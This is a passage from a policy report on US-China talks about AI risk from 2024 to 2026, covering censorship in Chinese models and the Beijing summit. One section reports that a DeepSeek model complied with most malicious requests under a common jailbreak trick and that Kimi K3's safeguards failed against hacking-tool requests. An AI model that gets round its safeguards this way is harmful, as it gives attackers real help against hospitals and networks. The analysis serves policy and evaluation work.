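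Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led an American team from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce was responsible for both subjects of the coming argument, since it housed the bureau that runs export controls and the new AI Safety Institute, which worked on testing models. The White House did not name the Commerce officials who attended.

Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side. With him came officials from:

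- the Ministry of Science and Technology;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology;
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planner;
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the Chinese internet;
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

Neither government listed its defence ministry, although the Americans had expected to discuss military uses of AI.

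The talks took place behind closed doors, and the public knows them mainly through the two readouts. The American one is Watson's second statement, which the White House issued on May 15. The foreign ministry posted the Chinese one on its North America department's WeChat blog, and an English version appears in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino…*

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
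|---|---|---|
| Name of the meeting | Talks on AI risk and safety | First intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries at every level of development are to benefit | AI should serve people and be beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Keep building a global consensus on safe AI | The United Nations should take the leading role |
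| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by the PRC | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The two governments' complaints attracted most of the attention. Keaten and Chan, in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, took them as a sign of tension over AI, which had become another flashpoint between the countries. Each government left the other's complaint out of its own readout.

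The two governments also disagreed about how to develop international rules for AI. They had found some common ground in March, when the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. But in his San Francisco speech, Blinken said the United States had first drafted its own guidance, the G7 democracies had then adopted the core of it, and the UN resolution had followed. China wanted the UN itself to lead, where every country has a vote and rich democracies are a small minority.

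Neither readout names a specific danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or describes how either country tests its models. The Chinese version reports one shared conclusion, that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

### Two different conversations

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment offered the best-known explanation of what went wrong. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted. He says former US officials have been among those sceptical of official AI talks with China, but he does not name them.

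A mismatch like this can ruin a meeting even if everyone is polite. Suppose an American specialist explains how a laboratory tests whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, then asks how Chinese laboratories do it. Someone who has run such a test can answer and ask a better question in return, but a diplomat who manages relations with North America can only promise to pass the question on. He may also suspect that the American is trying to learn how good Chinese models are.

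The two delegations differed less in expertise than in who led them. China sent officials from its science ministry and its internet regulator, some of whom presumably knew how the country supervises AI, while Chhabra and Center were policy officials. Yang's job covered the whole relationship with the United States, and in 2024 the technology restrictions were one of China's main grievances in that relationship.

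In Project Syndicate in August 2024, Karman Lucero pointed to how each government understands its own role. In the United States, sector regulators handle most AI rules. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, deals with medical products that use AI. The federal government has broad authority mainly over military uses and, arguably, chip exports. American officials therefore approach a dialogue as a discussion of specific dangers they can address. In Geneva, China's delegates also wanted to discuss economic development and who should write the world's rules, which helps explain why the state planner was there.

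The Americans did not keep strictly to extreme risks either. They had told reporters they would raise Beijing's use of AI, and they did. The complaint was legitimate, but it invited the Chinese to make one in return.

Singer says that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024, rightly in his view. Once Washington had ruled that out, it needed Chinese officials who cared about AI risk for its own sake, and Singer thinks there were too few of them then. In 2026 he wrote that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided".

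### Failure or useful start

Singer concludes that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Geopolitechs, introducing its translation in 2024, saw very limited consensus and no material outcome. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), however, reported that both governments had expressed satisfaction and that the lack of a joint statement had surprised nobody. In the state newspaper China Daily, Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024) cited experts who welcomed a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governing AI.

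The Americans had promised an exchange of views and got one, which partly supports the favourable view of the Geneva talks, but almost any meeting would meet that standard. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reports that Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University, proposed a harder test, whether the talks would continue, which Geneva failed.

The best evidence that the Geneva talks achieved something is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima six months later. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with producing that agreement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. government laboratory, calls the results of the talks modest and ranks the Lima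 statement as the most significant of them.

The Geneva talks plausibly contributed to the pledge, but the link is weak. The State Department was already pressing China to make such a pledge before the talks, and the two presidents made the pledge themselves. The talks may have helped by giving officials on both sides a reason to keep AI on the agenda between summits, but there is little basis for claiming they did more.

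So Singer's judgement seems closer to the truth. Both sides learned what the other would insist on, and the Chinese were willing to meet again. But their willingness does not prove that they had come to share the American interest in extreme risks, since they may simply have wanted another opportunity to complain about chips.

### The second round that never met

The Americans had expected more than one meeting. Before the Geneva talks, a senior official said that their results would influence future rounds. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, also wanted the dialogue to continue, according to China-US Focus.

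Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again near Beijing on August 27 and 28, 2024. According to the Chinese readout, they agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", a phrase diplomats use when they have no date (translated in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi - Jake Sullivan meeting in Beijing*). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) does not mention a second round and only lists "AI safety and risk" among the subjects on which the two men discussed next steps. But Sullivan told reporters the next day that they had discussed "work towards another round" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

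At that press conference, a Chinese reporter asked what the Biden administration still hoped to achieve before Biden's term ended in January. Sullivan named a stable relationship, progress against illegal drugs and deeper contact between the militaries, which he wanted to pass on to Biden's successor. He did not name AI in his answer, but said there were other issues as well.

Neither government appears to have explained publicly why the second round did not happen, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Lack of time alone was a serious obstacle. Officials had needed six months to get from Woodside to Geneva. At the same pace, a round agreed in late August would have met at the end of February 2025, five weeks after Biden left office. The administration could have moved faster, but Sullivan's answer suggests that AI was not his top priority.

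The dispute over technology made matters worse. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that export controls would probably remain a source of friction and that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the wider relationship. It also saw the coming American election as a threat to further rounds. In August, Wang told Sullivan that the United States should stop its "economic and technological suppression of China", according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Yet the Chinese agreed to a second round at the same meeting. The controls gave Beijing a reason not to hurry, but they do not seem to have led it to refuse further talks.

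Biden and Xi reviewed the work on AI risks when they met in Lima in November 2024, after Trump had won the election. The new administration had other priorities. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories described the administration's approach as promoting innovation and keeping regulation from hindering the industry. It also saw signs in a speech by Vice President JD Vance in Paris that the administration might move away from multilateral governance. A bilateral dialogue with Beijing was still possible under that approach, but the officials who had planned one had left.

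Some Chinese experts continued to call for the U.S. and Chinese governments to revive their dialogue on AI. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. When Trump went to Beijing that May, the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks for two years.

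## Opposing digital authoritarianism while talking to Beijing

On May 6, 2024, the State Department published a strategy for countering governments that use digital technology to control people, with China as a leading example. Eight days later, Seth Center, a department official, met in Geneva with a Chinese delegation that included the Cyberspace Administration, which censors the internet in China. Biden's officials saw no contradiction between opposing repression through sanctions, foreign aid and public criticism and being willing to discuss the risks of AI with any government whose companies build it. Trump's officials have kept talking to Beijing, but they complain more about Chinese propaganda and influence than about Chinese state surveillance.

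### What officials mean by the phrase

Digital authoritarianism is a state's use of digital technology to watch, censor and repress people at home or abroad. The law firm Baker McKenzie, describing a U.S. export initiative against digital authoritarianism, lists practices such as hacking journalists and political opponents and censoring information that a government finds threatening.

American officials most often point to Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, live. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* (2019) cites UN reports that China had detained more than a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities there. Police in Xinjiang feed information from cameras, checkpoints and phone searches into a database that picks out people to investigate. When Human Rights Watch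 reverse-engineered the police's mobile app in 2019, it found that the system flagged people for using too much electricity or rarely leaving home by the front door. Police could then send them to a camp without trial.

Censorship inside AI models is a newer concern. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A company that publishes its model for anyone to download may therefore export Chinese censorship along with it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose response to researchers was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Retraining can sometimes remove such censorship. A second model, which developers had made by distillation (training it on the first model's outputs), responded that the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs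 in "internment-type facilities".

Chinese companies also sell monitoring systems abroad. Ecuador bought a network of emergency cameras from them, and its domestic intelligence agency also received the footage. In September 2025, documents leaked from the Chinese company Geedge Networks showed that it had supplied internet filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

### Sanctions and export licences

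In the best-known American action against surveillance companies, the first Trump administration added 28 Chinese organisations to the Commerce Department's Entity List in October 2019. Foreign organisations on the list cannot receive American goods and technology without a licence. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were companies, among them the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlytek, which makes voice recognition software.

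The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) tied all 28 entities it added to a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Muslim minorities. The bureau based the action on American foreign policy interests. A 2018 law made this easier because, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) notes, it lists the protection of human rights among the purposes of export controls. The later controls on advanced chips rest mainly on national security, so Washington could in principle relax either set of controls without changing the other.

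The licence requirement covers every item subject to American export rules. Officials refuse applications by default, except for a few products such as equipment that protects people against chemical agents. A committee from several departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A negotiator who wanted to trade away a listing would have to persuade every department, unless the president intervened.

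Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the blacklisting would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. That is a narrower aim than ending the repression. The blacklisted companies survived, and one of them, SenseTime, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2021. Still, a government can reasonably refuse to supply technology for abuses even if it cannot stop them.

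Talks between the two governments continued after the listings. Commerce announced the listings on October 7, 2019, a few days before Vice Premier Liu He came to Washington for trade negotiations, and on October 11 the two sides announced the outline of a deal. But Trump had held back a harsher measure, sanctions on Chinese officials over the camps. In June 2020 he told the journalist Jonathan Swan that he had not imposed them because "we were in the middle of a trade deal", and his administration imposed them the following month.

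The Biden administration tried to get other countries to apply similar controls. In December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at the Summit for Democracy. The White House's *Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative Launched at the Summit for Democracy* (2021) described Xinjiang as a place "where the PRC continues to commit genocide". It also cited the U.S. listing of two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, which showed that the policy did not apply only to rivals.

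By March 2023, 24 governments, including the United States, had endorsed the initiative's code of conduct. They are expected to consider human rights when they review exports that buyers could misuse for serious abuses, and to share information about such trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) calls the code "voluntary, nonbinding". Ecuador endorsed the code despite its use of surveillance cameras, but Israel did not. U.S. law was stricter because a rule issued the same month made protecting human rights an explicit reason for requiring an export licence, according to JD Supra.

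### The strategy of May 2024 and the Geneva readout

The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) describes the PRC's "massive system of surveillance" and says Chinese companies "are now exporting their regulatory approach and technical capabilities" to help other governments monitor and repress people. It also accuses Beijing of using cyber operations against journalists and dissidents abroad. The department feared that AI would "improve authoritarian capabilities for surveillance and repression".

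The United States responded by offering other countries an alternative, which it called "digital solidarity". Poor countries often buy Chinese networks because they are cheap and come with loans and training, so criticism alone is unlikely to change their minds. The United States promised help with secure networks and technical training. For example, it had announced plans with Australia to invest $65 million in undersea cables for Pacific island countries.

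In the preface, Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to "work with any country or actor" committed to open, secure technology that "fosters resilient and democratic societies". By the State Department's account, the PRC could not meet that condition. The Geneva talks, which excluded joint research, therefore fell short of the cooperation Blinken had offered.

The American readout of the Geneva talks, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), sets out both policies in neighbouring sentences. U.S. officials "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". They also said that the two governments needed to keep talking about the dangers of AI, because doing so helps with "responsibly managing competition". On this view, the United States talks to a government because being out of touch with it is dangerous, and does not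 make good behaviour a condition of talking.

### Common text at the United Nations

In 2024 the two governments also supported each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. The first, led by the United States, passed without a vote on March 21. It calls on governments not to use AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", and affirms that people have the same rights online as offline. Taken literally, the resolution rules out the police database in Xinjiang.

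China led the second resolution, on helping developing countries build and use AI, and the United States co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it on July 1, again without a vote. It calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, language that Chinese diplomats could cite against American chip controls. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary.

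Neither resolution is binding or says who decides whether a country has complied, so each government could accept a passage that its rival might use against it. Both resolutions also leave out military AI. Chinese officials can endorse "human rights" while saying that they protect the right to development and safety from terrorism. In its May strategy, the State Department accused the PRC of trying to "co-opt and redefine" the term in international negotiations. American officials could likewise say that security controls are not discrimination.

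The votes still had some use. They gave developing countries a text that both powers supported, and they showed that diplomats could negotiate about AI while their governments fought over chips. But an incident channel needs more precise wording, because the officials on duty when an alert arrives must share a definition of "serious incident".

### What Trump's officials changed

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, has a section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It criticizes burdensome regulation, codes of conduct that promote foreign cultural agendas, and Chinese companies' attempts to shape technical standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls on American diplomats to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims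 to Win the AI Race* quotes this passage and argues that regulation annoys the administration more than China does.

Trump's policy shares its complaint about surveillance standards with Biden's. If an international body adopts a Chinese company's specification for facial recognition, governments that buy equipment to that standard may get features designed for Chinese police. Biden's officials responded with a rival set of rules based on human rights, but Trump's officials distrust most international rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China had published its own plan three days after the American one. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* reports that the Chinese plan calls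 for a system anchored in the UN, with "respect for national sovereignty". By leaving the UN discussions to others, Washington may give Beijing more of the influence that the Action Plan is meant to counter.

### Testing Chinese models for propaganda

The Action Plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, to evaluate the PRC's frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results where appropriate, according to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*.

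CAISI released its first such evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and included politically sensitive questions. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluation thus also promoted American companies, though that does not make its result wrong.

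A second evaluation was more revealing. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. For each question, the testers had a list of Party talking points and worked out what share of them the model's answer agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and it was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with those in the first report.)

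The Action Plan treats political bias in Chinese models mainly as a foreign influence on Americans. For Kimi, the language gap suggests that censorship mostly harms people who read Chinese, in China or elsewhere. That would make it more a matter of domestic repression, which Biden's officials had stressed, than of propaganda aimed at foreigners. DeepSeek's models may be different.

Later tests have focused on subjects other than censorship. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, two weeks before the Beijing summit, it reported on ability and cost but gave no censorship score. In July, American and British testers examined only the cyber skills of a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Censorship may have been left out for diplomatic reasons, but by then Chinese models that could help with cyberattacks were also a more urgent worry.

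Beijing can easily reply that the Trump administration also makes political demands of AI models. On the day it released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI", which tells federal agencies to buy only models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. China's rules reach much further. An American company that ignores the order loses government contracts, whereas a Chinese company that ignores the rules on "core socialist values" cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public. Still, American officials would find it easier to criticise political control of models if they did not attempt it themselves.

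### Human rights in the talks of 2026

Officials and reporters have named several subjects for the 2026 AI talks, but not human rights or repression.

The wider summits followed the same pattern. Days before Trump flew to Beijing in May, both houses of Congress adopted resolutions asking him to press for the release of six prisoners, including Gulshan Abbas, the sister of the Uyghur activist Rushan Abbas. According to IANS's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026), neither government's official statements after the summit mentioned human rights. Officials can raise a prisoner's case in private, which sometimes works better, but Rushan Abbas saw no immediate progress.

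Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Uyghur and Tibetan groups in exile again asked Trump to speak up, according to Radio Free Asia's *As Xi lands in Washington, Uyghurs and Tibetans press Trump* (2026). Beijing warned the Americans that human rights were one of its "red lines". Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur leader in exile, said a strong country would not make such a statement, according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur rights advocate blasts China’s ‘red lines’ warning ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Xi had given Biden a similar list of red lines in Lima in 2024. Human rights had been on the agenda alongside cybercrime and climate change when Barack Obama received Xi in Washington in 2015, according to *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026).

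The meaning of "misuse" also changed between Geneva and Washington. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans accused the PRC of misusing AI. In Washington in September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese readout that Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). If both governments work to prevent misuse, it becomes awkward for either to accuse the other of it.

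### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials reject the charge of repression. When the United States blacklisted the 28 organisations in 2019, the Foreign Ministry called the accusations an excuse to interfere in China's internal affairs. Officials say the camps were training centres that have since closed, and that the security measures are a response to terrorism. China has had terrorist attacks, including one in March 2014 in which attackers with knives killed 31 people at the railway station in Kunming. The government blamed separatists from Xinjiang.

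Terrorism cannot justify detaining people because of how they use their front door. In August 2022, the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, though it did not use the word genocide. But about five weeks later, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report, and several developing countries sided with China. American officials who speak of a common international standard have to take that vote into account.

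Chinese officials also accuse the United States of hypocrisy. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that American agencies were collecting communications on an enormous scale, including those of allied leaders. That was a serious abuse of power. Yet American newspapers could report it, and Congress ended the mass collection of domestic phone records in 2015, while a Uyghur whom the police database flags by mistake has no newspaper or legislature to turn to.

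Chinese officials see talk of human rights as a pretext for holding China back. Keaten and Chan reported that in Geneva they responded to the charge of misuse by complaining about American restrictions. Their suspicion is understandable, since the same Commerce Department bureau restricts cameras for human rights reasons and chips for military ones. But it explains the 2019 listings less convincingly, because those named police bureaus in small cities that posed no threat to American industry.

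### Whether risk can be separated from values

Some risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, are easy to separate from disputes over censorship. There is a precedent for keeping such subjects separate in the 1980s, when Secretary of State George Shultz negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons while regularly raising the cases of dissidents and of Jews whom the Soviet government would not allow to leave. He did not drop either subject to make progress on the other.

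The word "safety" is the first difficulty, because the Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security and covers political stability as well as accidents. Under Chinese regulation, a chatbot that explains how to organise a protest may be as unsafe as one that explains how to make a bomb. If the U.S. and Chinese delegations agree to exchange information on unsafe models, they may still disagree about which models those are.

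Suppose Beijing uses the incident channel to report that an AI agent abroad is attacking Chinese networks, and asks Washington who operates it. The operator might be a criminal gang, or it might be an exile group whose software helps people in Xinjiang get past the internet filters. If an American official gave Beijing the names of the group's members, Beijing could imprison their relatives.

Negotiators could reduce this danger by limiting the channel to physical harm, AI systems outside human control, and attacks on essential services. They could also limit the exchange to technical details of the AI system, with no information about its users. These limits would make some criminal cases harder to solve, but they would let American officials answer an alert without first having to judge whether Beijing was using it to find a dissident.

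### Safety methods in the hands of censors

Another worry is that AI safety research could help the Cyberspace Administration censor AI models. To stop a model from giving out instructions for nerve gas, developers collect examples of dangerous requests, train the model to refuse them, and add a filter that checks its answers. Testers then try to get around these defences, and the developers fix whatever the testers find. A censor can use the same method to make a model refuse questions about the Tiananmen massacre.

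But Chinese companies already do this, and American officials would have little to teach them. A technical standard that Chinese regulators issued in early 2024 requires developers to test a model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer.

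Chinese developers seem to have used these skills more on politics than on crime. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop tools for breaking into software. Persuading Chinese companies to guard against such uses would make hospitals safer without giving the censors much they don't already have.

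American officials should be more careful about sharing research on safeguards that survive retraining. Researchers are looking for these because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its existing safeguards. Durable safeguards would help keep gangs from using a model for cyberattacks, but the same techniques could make political censorship permanent. The DeepSeek model that denied the existence of the camps lost that trait when developers distilled it into another model, and a more durable technique might have preserved the denial. Tests that measure what a model can do are safer to share because they show a danger without providing a way to make a model's behavior permanent.

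### Silence as the price of access

Critics of the talks fear that Washington will stop condemning repression to keep Beijing in the talks, and they have some evidence. Trump admitted that he delayed sanctions in his first term for the sake of a trade deal. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which covered subsidiaries of listed surveillance companies, among many others. That November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

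Defenders of a quieter approach can reply that years of public criticism have not ended China's surveillance system in Xinjiang. They can also argue that a war started by mistake after an AI accident would be a catastrophe for everyone, including Uyghurs. On this argument, leaving the criticism out of a summit statement would be justified if it made that war less likely. Congress can still criticise China when the president prefers not to.

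But Beijing has shown little sign of demanding this silence in return for talking about AI. In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and Beijing still agreed in principle to another round. Chinese officials have cut off contact over Taiwan many times, but they are not known to have broken off AI talks over human rights. Trump's officials appear to have dropped the subject without finding out whether they had to. They could raise it again with little risk to the incident channel, preferably through the State Department, so that the people negotiating over alerts do not have to deliver the complaint.

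## The return to talks: the Beijing summit of May 2026 and the dispute over it

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments argued about AI chips for sixteen months and held no formal talks on AI's dangers. On May 14, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC from Beijing that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". The change came mainly because an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had alarmed both governments.

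### Sixteen months of silence

The new administration published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, and for more than a year it denounced the regulation of AI models. Since it did not want to regulate its own companies' models, it had no obvious reason to discuss such rules with China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that many people had expected Trump to restart the safety talks, but that Washington stayed lukewarm and concentrated on export controls and computing power.

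Some prominent Chinese figures were keener on talks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Relations between the two leaders were also improving. They had met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were in regular contact about trade. Washington therefore already had people in place when it wanted to talk about AI.

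### What Mythos changed

Anthropic said in April that its Mythos model had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software. Banks were an obvious target because they depend heavily on shared software. Bessent urged the financial sector to prepare, and by mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems, with smaller banks to follow, as Lawder reported. The White House spent a month arguing over how to regulate the release of such models, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

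Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Anthropic had given early access only to selected partners, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cited. The research firm IDC China warned of a "generational gap" in AI defences between China and the West.

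The U.S. government feared that criminals would get hold of a model like Mythos. The Chinese government had reason to fear that too, but it also had to consider that the United States, its main rival, already had such a model.

Trump had planned to visit Beijing in March but postponed the trip because of the war with Iran, according to Semafor's *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*. A March summit would have taken place before Anthropic announced Mythos, and AI might have remained a minor subject.

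### Two finance officials prepare

MeriTalk reported that Bessent organised the summit for the United States and confirmed that AI was on the agenda. On May 6, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks. Bessent was leading for the United States, but Beijing had not yet named a counterpart, according to Reuters' summary of the report. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* adds that Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had handled the subject for China until then. A week later, a source told Chen, a Reuters correspondent in Beijing, that China had proposed a formal mechanism led by Bessent and Liao.

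Neither the Treasury nor the Chinese finance ministry specialises in AI, which made them an odd pair for the job. But Bessent already managed the economic relationship with Beijing and was dealing with the threat to American banks. David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, had moved to an advisory role in March.

On May 10, American officials told reporters that they wanted "to open up a conversation" and see whether the two countries should have a channel for AI. Two officials told Reuters that substantive commitments were unlikely. China's foreign ministry, when asked about the plan, said it had no specific information to release.

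Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the delegation. Axios reported that the list of executives making the trip did not include the heads of the leading AI companies.

### What the two governments announced

Trump and Xi met on May 14 and 15 but signed nothing on AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The public learned about the AI discussions mainly from interviews.

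Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible, but that rivals would find it hard to agree on them. "It does not really work that way too much", he added, before saying that he wanted some guardrails anyway. When reporters asked on the flight home what kind he meant, he answered "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". One reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump replied "Could be, yeah", according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026).

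On May 17 the White House published a fact sheet on the summit's results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, new boards for trade and investment, rare earth supplies, 200 Boeing aircraft, and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. Bessent, by contrast, ranked the planned talks on AI "protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment.

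The fact sheet may have left out AI because its title promises results for workers, farmers and industry, and an agreement to hold talks does not itself increase exports. But the opening paragraphs cover Iran and North Korea, so the White House could have mentioned AI if it had wanted to. Trump's doubts about guardrails may be part of the reason it did not.

China formally confirmed the agreement first. On May 19, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). He gave no date, agenda or list of participants, and the White House had still not announced the dialogue.

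Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. By July, officials were planning for September, according to Quartz (2026). A September meeting would come four months after the summit, even though Mythos had supposedly made the matter urgent. The Biden administration had taken six months to get from a summit to a meeting.

### Bessent's case for talking

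Bessent's first reason was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The two governments can easily share this aim because neither is accused of anything. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that it also moves the conversation away from military competition between the two countries.

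Taken literally, though, the aim would require far more of China than of the United States. Anthropic can keep Mythos on servers it controls and choose its customers. Most Chinese models are open source, so criminals could obtain a Chinese equivalent on the day of its release. To prevent that, Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, or make them wait until testers had checked the safeguards. Criminals could still try to remove those safeguards after release. Neither government said in May whether the talks would cover such restrictions. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, was already warning against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and much else as security matters.

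His second reason was the American lead. He told CNBC in *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with the Chinese "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that they would be taking place if China had the same lead. He also said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world".

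Bessent went further at the Economic Club of New York on June 23. He said, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", and ranked that risk above safety and job losses, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). He said the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead".

This argument was useful at home because it let Bessent present the talks as a product of strength, but it is less helpful in the talks themselves. If a Chinese lead is more dangerous than an unsafe model, any precaution that slows an American company looks like a mistake, and Chinese officials can draw the same conclusion about their own companies.

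### Does Beijing talk because it is behind?

Bessent is partly right. If Lee's account of Chinese thinking is correct, the American lead in one area, finding and exploiting software flaws, gave Beijing a new reason to want both rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis. Beijing would have felt less exposed if Chinese companies had built Mythos first.

But the timing does not fit the broader claim. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Chinese delegation went to Geneva largely to complain about export controls. It was still ahead in 2025, when there were no talks and, by Geopolitechs' account, Washington was the reluctant party. Fu Ying and Zhao Hai were calling for cooperation or renewed talks before Anthropic announced Mythos. The change in the spring of 2026 was that Washington saw a danger it could not handle alone.

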